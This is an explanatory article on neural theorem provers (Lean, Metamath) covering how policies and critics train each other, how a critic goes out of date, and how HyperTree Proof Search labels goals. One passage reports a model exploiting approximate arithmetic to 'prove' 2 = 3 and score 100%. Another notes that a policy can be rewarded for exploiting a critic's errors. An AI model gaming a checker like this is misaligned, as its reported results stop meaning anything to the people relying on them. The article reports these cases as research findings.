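# Critics and policies that train each other in online theorem proving

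## Provers, critics and online training

Automated theorem proving uses computers to find mathematical proofs. In its formal branch, the theorem and proof are both written in a language precise enough for software called a proof assistant to check every step. Lean is a leading proof assistant, and Metamath, a simpler one with a single rule of substitution, has also been used to test provers. A neural theorem prover uses a language model to write the proof. Many of these provers have two learned parts: a policy, which proposes the next step, and a critic, which scores how promising a position is. Developers often train both parts on the prover's own searches, so the critic influences which proofs the policy learns from, and the policy influences which positions the critic learns from.

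### A small proof in Lean

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) includes a proof short enough to follow in full. It shows that for natural numbers, if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. Lean begins with one goal, which consists of a statement to prove and the hypotheses available for proving it. Here the statement is n + k ≤ m + k, and the hypothesis, named h₀, is n ≤ m.

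A tactic is one proof step. It either closes a goal or replaces it with new goals. The proof opens with the tactic `induction k`, which puts two goals in place of the original one:

- the base case, n + 0 ≤ m + 0;
- the induction step, n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, with n + k ≤ m + k as an extra hypothesis.

These two goals now make up the tactic state, Lean's term for everything open at one point of a proof. The tactic `exact h₀` closes the base case, because adding zero changes nothing and the statement is therefore the same as the hypothesis. For the induction step, a rewriting tactic uses a library theorem to drop the "+ 1" from both sides of the inequality. That leaves n + k ≤ m + k, which is the induction hypothesis. A second `exact` closes this last goal and completes the proof, which has worked backward from the theorem to things already known.

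An empty list of goals does not guarantee a valid proof, because tactics are programs that can produce faulty proofs or leave work undone. The kernel, a small trusted program inside the proof assistant, makes the final decision to accept or reject a finished proof. Lample and colleagues run the kernel's check after each tactic. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe a prover that replays the chosen tactics on the original theorem once its search reports success, then puts the result through Lean's ordinary checking. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, found that the interface between their prover and Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they export every proof as standalone Lean code and verify it separately.

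An accident that Lample and colleagues report shows how a learning system can exploit an inexact checker. An early version of their small proving environment for equalities and inequalities verified constant expressions with approximate arithmetic. The model found a "proof" that 2 = 3. It took the exponential of both sides twice, changed the signs and took the exponential once more. Both sides were then so close to zero that the software rounded them to 0.0 and accepted 0 = 0. Loopholes like this one let the model prove any statement, and it scored 100%. They fixed this by allowing automatic numerical checks only for rational numbers, where the arithmetic is exact.

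A sound kernel closes that kind of hole, but it checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may itself be wrong. The same team's prover found a valid proof of a faulty Lean version of an olympiad problem. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, which made the Lean version easier than the original problem. The proof fails on the corrected statement.

### Why one tactic is enough and one goal is not

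At each goal, the prover can choose from many tactics, such as induction, and only one has to work. If a tactic creates several goals, though, the prover must prove all of them. Proof search therefore alternates between "or" and "and" conditions, which Wang and colleagues build into their search tree. An OR node counts as solved once any of its children is solved, and an AND node only when all of them are.

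Proof search resembles a two-player game in which one player chooses the best tactic and an opponent chooses the hardest remaining goal. But unlike a weak move in chess, which need not lose the game, a bad tactic can easily leave a goal that has no proof, and the search may then spend much of its budget on that goal. Lean does not warn that the goal is unprovable. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a tactic that raises no error as a sound step of reasoning, even if it contributes nothing to finishing the proof.

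Splitting a proof into separate goals lets a prover work on each one independently and spend more time on the harder ones. Kripner and Straka illustrate this with induction, where the goals are the base case and the induction step. Goals can't always be separated, because two of them sometimes share a placeholder for a term that the proof has yet to supply, and choosing the term in one goal fixes it in the other. Wang and colleagues keep such goals together in a single state.

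### The policy and the critic

The policy is the model that proposes tactics for a goal or tactic state. It has to generate them because the possible tactics can't all be listed in advance. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that a tactic may contain a mathematical expression that appears nowhere in the problem, such as the number that witnesses "there exists an x". Their prover sampled eight tactics each time it expanded a tactic state and made up to 512 expansions per search. Even with only eight tactics per expansion, the number of open possibilities grows exponentially with depth, so the search needs a way to choose which state to expand next.

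The critic scores a goal or tactic state by estimating either the chance that it will be proved or how much work remains to prove it. Lample and colleagues use a probability, while Kripner and Straka train their critic to predict the depth of the remaining proof, negated so that higher is better. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's olympiad prover, also has both a policy network and a critic, called a value network ("value" is the usual word for a critic's score). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the policy network as the intuition for what to do next and the value network as a judgement of how good or difficult the situation is.

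The policy and critic are often the same neural network. In *Aristotle* (2025), a prover from the company Harmonic, both use the same model and prompt, except for a token that marks the task. When the network is shared, an update meant for the policy can also change the critic's scores.

Holophrasm and MetaGen-IL, two Metamath systems older than the current generation of provers, each had a model that scored goals. Among provers built on large language models, training a critic on the prover's own searches goes back to GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever developed at OpenAI and described in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). Without a critic, GPT-f expanded the goal whose preceding tactics had the highest total log-probability under the policy. Every extra tactic lowers that total, so the search tended to stay shallow.

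To train a critic, Polu and Sutskever ran searches on the training theorems and labelled each goal P if the search had proved it and N if it had not. They then trained the model to predict the label and used the predicted probability of P as the goal's score. The search ranked each goal by the product of its score and those of its siblings, the other goals produced by the same tactic, because all of them need proofs. The new critic then guided new searches, which supplied labels for the next round of training. Polu explained in Rute and Polu (2020), an exchange on the Lean community's chat server, that steps the kernel rejects never enter the search tree and never receive a value.

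Two rounds of this training raised the share of validation theorems that the 700-million-parameter model proved from 42.56% to 47.21%. Retraining only the policy on the same schedule raised it to 43.15%, so nearly all of the improvement depended on having the critic. The critic accounted for less of the improvement in a 160-million-parameter model, which started at 34.79% and reached 38.34% with the policy alone and 40.70% with both. The experiment does not separate two possible benefits of the critic, better guidance during the test and better training data beforehand.

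Polu and Sutskever also found that overfitting to the training theorems, which did little harm in a single round of training, "dramatically" hurt the repeated cycle. They guessed that the model became too optimistic about its own predictions on those theorems and the searches stopped exploring. They did not test this, but they took care afterwards to stop training early.

### Three jobs for a critic

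GPT-f used its critic only to order the search. A poor critic wastes computing time and may cause the prover to miss theorems, but it cannot get a false proof past the kernel. How much a good critic helps depends on the rest of the system. When Wang and colleagues fixed every predicted value in their trained prover at zero, it solved 193 of 244 test problems instead of 195. The critic had a clearer effect on proof length, which averaged 16.5 tactics with it and 17.4 without it on the problems that both versions solved.

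A critic can also help choose which proofs the policy trains on. Later in its training, the REAP prover made several attempts at each theorem and kept at most two successful proofs, those with the lowest estimated cost at the root of the search tree. The search computes that cost by averaging over many visits, so it may well include some of the critic's guesses, though Wang and colleagues do not say so explicitly. Lean had already verified every candidate, so the selection affects which correct proofs the policy imitates and therefore what style of proof it learns.

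The remaining use for a critic is to reward the policy, though none of the provers described so far needs one for this. GPT-f's policy learns by imitating tactics from completed proofs, and Kripner and Straka define the reward as minus the depth of a finished proof tree, which can be counted directly. But finished proofs are rare on hard theorems, so a developer may want to reward progress along the way, for instance whenever the critic's score goes up. The policy can then be rewarded for exploiting the critic's errors. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* scores individual tactics using Lean's verdicts instead of a learned critic.

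### Training in rounds and training during the search

Expert iteration is the older way to organise the cycle, in which developers fix a model, run searches with it, train on the proofs found and repeat. Polu and colleagues did this for eight rounds on about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library. After each round they pooled the successful searches from all rounds so far, removed duplicates and fine-tuned the same base model again from its original state. Pass@1 on held-out mathlib theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%, where pass@k is the share of theorems that a prover solves in at least one of k separate attempts. Rounds can be slow and take a lot of compute. For GPT-f, sampling proofs for the whole training set took roughly 20,000 GPU-hours each time. The policy and critic also stay fixed during a round, so later searches in that round don't benefit from earlier ones.

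Online training removes the wait by running search and training at the same time. In the HyperTree Proof Search system, many copies of the prover search continuously and send their results to machines that train continuously, and every five minutes the searching copies load the latest policy and critic. Lample and colleagues compared refreshing every five minutes with refreshing every hour, every six hours and never in their equations environment, and more frequent refreshes gave better results throughout. They read this as confirming the advantage of online training over expert iteration, which is reasonable, with two reservations. They tried the intermediate rates only in that environment (on Metamath they compared against a model that never updated). And because the policy and critic refresh together, the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from a fresher critic.

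Many systems fall between the two. Kripner and Straka alternate between collecting a set number of new proof steps and making a set number of training updates. Wang and colleagues began with full passes over about 25,000 problems, then switched to small batches, with an update after each, when progress flattened.

Much of the evidence on such provers comes from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal problems at olympiad and undergraduate level, half for validation and half for testing. *MiniF2F* (2021) acknowledges that the benchmark has thin coverage of geometry and combinatorics. The strongest language-model provers now solve nearly all of its problems (Kripner and Straka cite 99.6% for one of them, Seed-Prover), so scores on it are more useful for comparing training methods at a given model size than for measuring how capable the best provers are.

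Under either schedule, the policy trains on valid proofs, provided it learns only from those the kernel has accepted. The critic's labels are less reliable. A goal labelled "proved" has a proof, but "not proved" means only that one or more searches failed to find one. Polu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these goals may be provable but were never reached by the search. The policy and the critic both affect which goals the search reaches, so when they train each other, they also influence which goals the critic learns to treat as unproved.

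## Two ways a critic goes out of date

A critic that scored goals accurately when its training ended can become unreliable as the policy improves. The policy may start to reach states unlike any in the critic's training data. The right scores for familiar states may also change, because a stronger policy can prove goals that it could not prove before. A stale critic, meaning one that learned from an earlier policy's searches, can have both problems at once.

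### Provable, and provable by this prover

Whether a goal has a proof is a fact of logic, and training a prover doesn't change it. Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, distinguish this fact from the chance that a particular prover finds a proof. They call a state provable within a budget of calls to the proof assistant if some sequence of steps leads to a finished proof within that budget, regardless of which prover is used. Each prover also has a probability of reaching a finished proof from that state within the budget. For an ideal prover, this probability would be 1 wherever such a proof exists and 0 everywhere else. Real provers have a probability below 1 for some provable states, and training changes that probability.

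Suppose a goal needs one particular tactic, and the search samples only eight tactics. If the policy proposes the right tactic 2% of the time, the search succeeds about 15% of the time. If training raises the 2% to 20%, the search succeeds about 83% of the time. A critic that had correctly learned to score this goal at 0.15 before the training would now score it far too low, even though the goal hasn't changed.

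A larger search budget can also make a critic out of date, even if the policy doesn't change. Wang and colleagues doubled the budget at each stage of REAP's training, from 512 simulations (passes through the search tree) to 8,192, so goals that couldn't be proved early in training might be provable later.

Critics that predict the remaining work can also go out of date. The shortest proof of a goal has a fixed length, but the critic learns from whichever proofs the prover found. Kripner and Straka prune redundant tactics from NanoProof's proofs before training on them, and in one representative run they could simplify 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. Pruning can lower the depth that the critic learns for a goal, even though the goal hasn't changed. NanoProof also keeps successful proofs in a replay buffer and continues to train on them, so the critic may keep learning depths from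 an earlier policy's proofs.

### Splitting the error

An inequality separates the two problems. For any state, let C be the old critic's score, V_old the old prover's true chance of success, and V_new the new prover's. "Prover" means the policy together with its search and budget. If the critic steers the search, it is also part of the prover, so V_new assumes the old critic is still in place.

At a single state, the distance from C to V_new can't be more than the distance from C to V_old plus the distance from V_old to V_new. Averaging over the states that the new policy visits gives:

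average |C − V_new| ≤ average |C − V_old| + average |V_old − V_new|

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, ignoring its sign. The first term on the right is the old critic's error about the old prover, measured on the states the new policy visits. Accuracy checks during the critic's training would have used the states the old policy visited, where the critic may have been much more accurate. The last term is the change in the correct scores.

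Suppose the critic's average error is 0.05 on familiar states and 0.4 on unfamiliar ones, and that unfamiliar states make up 20% of the new policy's visits. The first term is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the prover's true success rate on the visited states also rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and doesn't fall on any of them, the last term is 0.2 and the bound becomes 0.32. Most of that comes from the prover's improvement. Training the critic on the unfamiliar states with labels from the old prover might cut its error there to 0.05, but the bound would still be 0.25.

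The gap may be much smaller than the bound, because the errors can partly cancel. A critic that overestimated the old prover may be about right for a stronger one. With the numbers above, the average gap could be from 0.08 to 0.32.

Not every numerical error harms the search. If a search expands the highest-scoring goal first, only the order of the scores matters, so a critic that misses a uniform rise of 0.2 in every goal's chance of success still ranks the goals correctly. The same error can mislead a search that multiplies the scores of the goals created by one tactic, as GPT-f's did. For example, if one tactic leaves two goals, each with a chance of 0.6, and another leaves a single goal with a chance of 0.4, the products are 0.36 and 0.4, and the single goal comes first. Once every chance has risen by 0.2, the products are 0.64 and 0.6, so the pair should come first, but the stale critic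 would still put the single goal first.

### States the critic has never seen

A critic's average error on its training data limits its average error under a new policy only to the extent that the old and new policies visit the same states. The limit depends on the visit-frequency ratio, which is how often the new policy visits a state divided by how often the old policy visited it. If a state's ratio is three, an error there counts three times as heavily in the new average. So if no state's ratio exceeds three, the average error can at most triple, say from 0.05 to 0.15.

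If the old policy never visited a state, the ratio has a zero denominator, so no multiple of the old error limits the new error. The critic could be wrong by as much as its scale allows, which is up to 1 for a probability.

Taken literally, this applies to most goals deep in a proof, since even renaming a variable changes the text. In practice a critic generalises from similar goals, and developers can help it do so. Kripner and Straka randomly rename and reorder hypotheses in NanoProof's training examples, which should make such superficial differences matter less, though they did not test how much this helps. Goals from an unfamiliar branch of mathematics are harder, and any guarantee about the critic's score there has to assume something about how the chances of success vary between goals.

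Sonoda and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they analyse a simplified prover that always takes the tactic with the highest estimated chance of leading to a proof and never backtracks. They assume that states close together under some measure of distance have similar chances of leading to a proof, and that the training examples cover the region where the prover operates. The estimates can then go wrong in three ways: the model may be unable to represent the true values, the examples may be too sparse, and the labels may be noisy because each rests on only a few search outcomes.

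Suppose these errors together never exceed ε. The prover may overrate a poor tactic by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so each choice can lower its chance of success by up to 2ε. Over a whole proof attempt, its chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε times the average number of steps it takes. With an error of 0.01 and an average of ten steps, the loss could reach 20 percentage points. The loss is smaller when the best tactic is usually clearly better than the others, because small errors then seldom change the choice.

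If a new prover leaves the covered region, Sonoda and colleagues write, "the bound no longer certifies its behavior" without further assumptions. Their analysis is also less informative about scores that change with the prover, because their estimates are meant to match the ideal prover's chance of success, which stays fixed. They acknowledge that labels from real searches only approximate that chance, and they count the resulting bias as part of the model's error.

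The worked example may make the critic look more reliable than it is, because it treats the unfamiliar 20% of states as a random sample. A search favours high scores, so among unfamiliar goals it tends to expand the ones that the critic overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect outside theorem proving. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score stops tracking quality. This is a general account from a survey, and it does not measure how strong the effect is in provers.

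### The same problem in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, encountered the problem of unfamiliar states well before current provers existed. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) first consider a learner trained only on states the expert visited. On those states it makes a mistake with probability ε, and the task takes T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the learner would make about Tε of them.

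But one mistake can take the learner to a state that the expert never demonstrated, and the learner may then err at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can lead to mistakes on up to T steps, so the expected total can reach T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, that is as many as 4 mistakes instead of 0.2. Ross and colleagues note that the total does grow with the square of T in some problems.

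Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It runs the current learner, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains again. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the learners performs nearly as well on its own states as the best single policy could have done on all the states collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

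How much this helps depends on whether the expert could recover from a mistake. If the expert could recover within a few steps, the total loss from the learner's mistakes grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, the guarantee may be no better than before. A bad tactic can ruin a proof attempt by leaving an unprovable goal, but a proof search can go back and try something else. By contrast, a learner steering a car in a racing game, one of Ross and colleagues' test problems, has to continue from wherever it ends up.

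Like the learner in DAgger, a critic needs labels for the states that the current policy reaches. DAgger's expert doesn't change, so its old labels stay correct, but a critic's labels come from the prover's own searches, and some become wrong as the prover improves. Adding new examples to the old ones can therefore teach the critic about new states while it keeps learning outdated scores for old ones.

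### How far provers move during training

Measurements from several systems show that training changes the proofs a policy produces. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that searches without a critic and is trained by expert iteration. Between an earlier round of training and a later one, the mean length of its proofs rose from 10.2 tactics to 16.7. The earlier proofs clustered between 6 and 12 tactics, while some of the later ones ran past 30. The lengths of individual tactics changed less. Tactics of 1 to 10 tokens became about 2.3% less common, and those of 11 to 50 tokens slightly more common.

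Xin and colleagues interpret the longer proofs as a sign that the prover was getting better at hard theorems. That is plausible, but some of the increase in length may come from how they selected the theorems. In each round they removed the statements that the prover could already solve with its most confident tactics, and any others it went on to prove, so the statements left for later rounds were harder. Either way, a critic trained on the earlier round would have been unprepared, because it had seen few goals with 20 tactics still to go.

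Proofs can also get shorter. On a fixed set of problems, Wang and colleagues found that REAP's proofs shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66.

*Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) studies a prover that writes a complete proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries to repair what failed. A state consists of a problem, a failed proof and the error messages, and the critic estimates which failed proof is most worth repairing. As the prover learns to make repairs, the failed proofs change, because many are now failed repairs of earlier attempts. Li and colleagues therefore continue to train the prover on its own recent failures.

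They also tested whether repaired proofs differ from proofs written from scratch. For each of a set of hard miniF2F problems, they compared the two groups by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. On most of the problems, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that both groups came from the same distribution. This shows that repairing leads a prover to different proofs, but both groups came from the same prover, and a direct test of staleness would compare an earlier policy with a later one. Edit distance also measures differences in wording, which may have little to do with how hard a proof is to complete.

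Some kinds of failure were missing from the training data. When the larger of the two provers attempted the hard problems, 2.86% of its errors came from exceeding Lean's maximum recursion depth. The prover repaired 0.00% of these errors, which also made up 0.00% of the errors in its training data. This is consistent with the prover coping badly with unfamiliar states. But unfamiliarity can't explain all of its failures, because the prover did equally badly on a type of nested tactic error that was about as common in training (3.08%) as in the test (3.14%).

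All these figures describe what the policy produces, and they aren't enough to infer the critic's error. Depending on how well it generalises, a critic might stay accurate through a large shift or fail after a small one.

### Measuring the critic itself

Developers usually judge a critic by how many more theorems the prover solves with its help. Li and colleagues retrained their critic over several rounds, each time on searches guided by the previous version. With 256 attempts per problem, their larger prover solved 110 of 660 Putnam competition problems when the critic chose what to work on, and 104 when the choice was random. This suggests that the critic helped somewhat, but it doesn't show how accurate the scores were or whether they got worse as the prover changed. The critic was trained only to rank attempts, so its scores aren't probabilities and can't be checked against a success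 rate.

The closest thing to a measurement of a prover critic's error comes from Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*. Their system first asks a general-purpose language model for five complete proofs of each theorem. For the theorems still unsolved, the same model acts as the critic, with no special training, and estimates the probability that a further search will succeed. Acharya and colleagues ran the system with two models and compared the estimates with the results:

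| Critic's estimate | Solved with Claude Haiku 5.5 | Solved with GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2 of 23 | 1 of 29 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 9 of 11 | 14 of 17 |
| 0.6 or more | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

The critic was good at identifying theorems that the system would fail to prove, but it underestimated the system's chances on theorems it rated higher. Across both models, the system solved 12 of the 25 theorems rated between 0.1 and 0.3, and 23 of the 28 rated between 0.3 and 0.6. It did no better on those rated 0.6 or more, solving 25 of 31. The groups are small, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

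The critic also influenced the results it was predicting. A theorem it rated below 0.1 received at most two rounds of search instead of ten, which made failure more likely. The effect was probably modest, since rival methods solved at most two of these theorems with their full budgets. Still, when Acharya and colleagues removed the critic, the system solved one more theorem with Claude Haiku 5.5 and five more with GPT-6 Luna.

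Neither model changed during the experiment, so the results can't show how a critic goes out of date. A similar comparison could, if developers saved the policy and critic at several points in training. They would take states from a later policy's searches, run the later prover from each one, and compare its success rate with the earlier critic's scores. Running the earlier prover from the same states would show how much of the difference comes from the critic's errors on unfamiliar states and how much comes from the correct scores changing with the prover.

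Such an experiment would take a lot of compute. Grouping states by score, as in the table, takes only one search per state, but errors in opposite directions within a group can cancel out. Measuring the error at individual states takes many searches per state, because even 100 leave a standard error of 0.05 when the true chance is near one half. At that rate, 200 states would take 20,000 searches for each prover tested. No one appears to have published such a measurement for a theorem prover.

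## HyperTree Proof Search: retraining the critic on its own searches

HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS) is the search algorithm behind Evariste, the prover that Lample and colleagues built at Meta. Evariste's critic starts the online phase untrained, learns to score goals from the searches it helps guide, and keeps learning as the policy improves. GPT-f also trained its critic on its own searches, but it updated the critic only once per round and used labels that recorded only whether a search had proved a goal. HTPS updates its critic continuously and trains it partly on the search's own estimates.

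The figures below come from the NeurIPS 2022 version of the paper. The May 2022 preprint by Lample and colleagues has the same results for the critic experiments and a longer explanation of the search.

### Selecting a partial proof

HTPS stores its search as a graph with the theorem at the root. Each tactic links a goal to the subgoals it leaves, if any. Because one link can lead to several subgoals, the graph is a hypergraph. A proof is a hypertree within it that has one tactic for each goal, no circular reasoning and no goals left unproved. The search grows the graph in repeated passes until it finds a proof or runs out of budget. Each pass consists of selection, expansion and back-propagation.

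Selection starts at the theorem and picks a tactic. It then picks a tactic for each resulting goal and continues downwards until it reaches goals that are already solved or not yet expanded. The result is a partial proof, and proving its open goals would prove the theorem. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero used to play chess and Go, follows only one path from the root in each pass. In theorem proving, that path might miss a goal that looks easy but has no proof. It is practical for HTPS to follow every goal at once because most tactics leave only one or two.

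To choose between tactics at a goal g, the search keeps two numbers for each tactic t. N(g, t) counts how often it has selected t at g, and W(g, t) adds up the values that came back from those visits. The average value is Q(g, t) = W(g, t) / N(g, t). A rule called PUCT, which AlphaZero also used, then selects the tactic with the highest value of:

Q(g, t) + c × P(t | g) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(g, t))

P(t | g) is the policy's probability for the tactic, ΣN is the total number of visits to all the tactics at g, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Q is high for tactics that have led to promising goals. The rest of the formula is high for tactics with a high policy probability and few visits. It shrinks as a tactic gets more visits, so the choice comes to depend mostly on Q, which incorporates the critic's scores. HTPS sets Q to 0.5 for a tactic with no visits, since it has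 no average yet, and to 1 for a tactic that has already solved the goal.

Neural networks run more efficiently on batches, so HTPS selects several partial proofs before expanding any of them. It adds a temporary visit to each tactic it selects so that it doesn't keep selecting the same partial proof. This raises the visit count in both denominators and adds nothing to W, so the tactic scores lower until the real result arrives.

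Lample and colleagues also tried a rule called Regularized Policy. It sets the probabilities of all the tactics at a goal together, aiming for a high average Q while staying close to the policy's probabilities. It allows larger departures from the policy as visits increase. This rule worked better in Equations, their small environment for equalities and inequalities, while PUCT worked better on Metamath and Lean. The Equations results below therefore probably come from Regularized Policy, although both rules use the same Q.

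### Expanding the open goals

The policy next samples tactics for each unexpanded goal in the partial proof, between 8 and 48 of them depending on the settings of that search. The proving environment runs each one and rejects those that fail. If several tactics leave the same set of goals, HTPS keeps only one (in Lean, the fastest). It then updates the status of the goals:

- A goal is solved if some tactic closes it outright or leaves only solved goals.
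- It is invalid if the environment rejected every sampled tactic, or if the tactics that ran all lead to invalid goals.
- Otherwise it is unsolved.

A change in a goal's status can spread up the graph. Solving one goal may complete the proof of its parent, and one invalid goal rules out the tactic that produced it. HTPS removes such tactics from the graph so that it doesn't waste time on them in later passes.

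An invalid goal may still have a proof if the policy didn't sample the right tactic. To remove circular reasoning, HTPS also deletes tactics that lead back to a goal higher up in the same partial proof. Lample and colleagues acknowledge that this may remove some valid proofs.

### Passing values back to the theorem

After expansion, the search gives each goal at the end of the partial proof a value of 1 if it is solved, 0 if it is invalid, and the critic's score otherwise. It then works back towards the theorem, multiplying the values of the subgoals that each goal's selected tactic leaves to get that goal's value, because all of the subgoals need proofs.

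Lample and colleagues illustrate one pass with numbers. At the theorem g, the search selects tactic t₁, which leaves goals g₀ and g₁. The selected tactic for g₀ leaves g₂ and g₃, and the one for g₁ leaves only g₄. Expansion solves g₂, and the critic scores g₃ at 0.1 and g₄ at 0.4. The values are:

- g₀ = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
- g₁ = 0.4
- g = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

Before this pass, t₁ had one visit and a total value of 0.5, so its Q was 0.5. It now has two visits and a total of 0.54, so its Q falls to 0.27. The search makes the same kind of update at g₀ and g₁.

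The effect on the next selection depends on the other tactics. The first alternative, t₀, has one visit with a value of 0.3, and t₂ has no visits. (The figure prints a total value of 0.1 for t₂, which must be a slip, since a tactic gains value only when it gains a visit.) The example gives no policy probabilities, so suppose they are 0.3 for t₀, 0.5 for t₁ and 0.2 for t₂, and that c is 1. The PUCT scores are then:

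| Tactic | Before the pass | After the pass |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| t₁ | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| t₂ | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The search would try t₂ next. If the critic had given g₃ 0.8 and g₄ 0.9, t₁ would have scored 0.90, and the search would have selected it again.

Multiplying the values assumes that the goals succeed or fail independently, an assumption Lample and colleagues make for simplicity. But goals from the same tactic are often related, so a policy that can prove one may well be able to prove the other. If two goals each have a 0.5 chance of being proved and always succeed together, the chance of proving both is 0.5, but HTPS would compute 0.25. The product also falls quickly as the number of open goals grows. Ten goals at 0.9 each give a value of about 0.35, so the search favours partial proofs with little left to do.

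### The training loop

Lample and colleagues first pretrain a transformer on the source code of mathematics papers. They then fine-tune it as a policy on existing proofs, or on synthetic ones in Equations. Finally, they train the policy and critic online. The policy needs the first two stages because a randomly initialised model would never sample a valid tactic, so the search would produce nothing to train on. The critic can start untrained because even a search with poor scores produces some solved and invalid goals to train it on.

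One network serves as both policy and critic, with the same weights. To score a goal, the system gives the network the goal and a marker for the critic's task, then restricts its output to "provable" or "unprovable". The score is the probability of "provable". Because the weights are shared, the critic starts with what the network has already learned about goals, but it has not yet been trained to judge them.

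During online training, a controller assigns statements to each copy of the prover. The main Lean run used 200 prover copies and 32 trainers, which update the model.

The policy learns only from successful searches. The system extracts a minimal proof of the theorem from each one, with every step already checked by the environment, and trains the policy to produce the tactic used at each goal in that proof. "Minimal" means the fewest steps in Metamath and Equations, and the least processor time in Lean.

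The critic learns from failed searches as well. Its label for a goal depends on how the search left it:

| Goal at the end of the search | Critic's label |
|---|---|
| Solved | 1 |
| Invalid | 0 |
| Unsolved, with visits above a threshold | W/N for the tactic the search ranks highest |
| Unsolved, with fewer visits | None |

If the search in the example had ended after that pass, with enough visits to g and with t₁ ranked highest, the label for g would have been 0.27. Such a label is a bootstrapped target because it depends partly on the critic's own scores. The value of 0.04 from the latest pass combines the fact that g₂ is solved with two of the critic's estimates.

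W/N can be more informative than the critic's first score for a goal because it includes results from deeper in the search. But it averages over the whole search, so early estimates still count after later visits produce better-informed ones. If the first eight visits to a goal return 0.2 and the last two return 0.9, the goal's label is only 0.34.

HTPS stores training examples for the policy and the critic in separate queues of limited size. Once a queue is full, each new example replaces the oldest. Unlike DAgger, HTPS therefore gradually drops labels from earlier versions of the prover, as these labels may be out of date. They disappear sooner when the queue is smaller or the provers fill it faster. Training batches are sampled uniformly from each queue.

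Training also continues on the existing proofs from fine-tuning. These proofs show which tactic to use at each goal, which helps keep the policy from drifting too far from known proofs. They have no critic labels, so the critic learns only from the provers' searches. Lample and colleagues also keep the learning rate constant after a warm-up period, rather than reducing it towards zero as training schedules often do, because the model and its data keep changing.

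Each search also uses randomly chosen settings, such as a budget of 1,000 to 10,000 expansions and a value of c from 0.01 to 100. A goal may be solved under some settings and not others, and since the critic's only input is the goal, it has to learn something like an average over all of them. One setting, at three of its four possible levels, reduces values with depth as they pass up the tree. Labels from those searches presumably include this reduction, so they wouldn't be pure estimates of the chance of a proof. Random settings still helped on Equations, where the prover solved 78.1% of the problems with them and 73.8% with fixed ones. On Metamath, fixed settings were 1.2 points better on validation theorems and 1.2 points worse on test theorems.

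### What the critic added

Lample and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no critic and a version that trained its critic on "hard" labels like GPT-f's, which are 1 for solved goals and 0 for all others, including unsolved ones. The full system's "soft" labels differ only for unsolved goals, which get W/N.

| Version | Equations | Metamath validation | Metamath test |
|---|---|---|---|
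| Soft labels | 78.1% | 68.6% | 57.4% |
| No critic | 65.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |
| Hard labels | 63.1% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The Equations figures are the share of 160 identities that the prover solved at least once during training. The Metamath figures are pass@8 scores after training. Lample and colleagues did not report this comparison for Lean, where experiments take more processor time.

A critic with soft labels therefore added 12.5 points (20 identities) on Equations and 5.2 points on the Metamath test. Each result comes from one training run and one evaluation, because repeating them would have cost too much, so there are no error bars. The gap of 20 identities is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between hard labels and no critic is only four identities, and another run might reverse it.

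Without the critic, the search gives every open goal a value of 0.5, so a partial proof with one open goal is worth 0.5 and one with three is worth 0.125. The search therefore favors partial proofs with fewer open goals. It also still uses the policy's probabilities and its record of solved and invalid goals, so the critic's benefit is the improvement it adds to this existing guidance.

The comparison may also include an effect on the policy itself, because only the full system trains on critic labels, and that training changes weights the policy shares. As with GPT-f, the Metamath result also doesn't distinguish the effect of better guidance at test time from that of better training data.

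The choice of proofs used to train the policy mattered more than the critic did. The 78.1% on Equations came from a policy trained on minimal proofs of every solved goal, including goals outside the final proof. Training on every proof the search found for those goals lowered the result to 40.6%. Training only on minimal proofs of the theorem itself gave 71.3% on Equations but was the best choice on Metamath validation theorems, at 68.6%. The critic comparison therefore used different policy data in the two environments, which makes it harder to say why the critic helped more in one than the other.

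Lample and colleagues also tried a method closer to AlphaZero's, in which the policy imitates the search's preferences at every well-visited goal, whether or not the search proved it. The critic's scores influence those preferences, so they also affect the policy's training. This method reached only 37.5% on Equations. Learning from all the proofs of the theorem also gave 37.5%, so the critic's influence may not have caused the low score.

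### Why hard labels did worse than no critic

Lample and colleagues attribute the poor result on Equations to excessive pessimism. A goal can be unsolved because the budget ran out one step before a proof, because the search explored another branch instead, or because the search stopped after proving the theorem another way. Hard labels assign all these goals the same 0 as a goal for which every sampled tactic failed.

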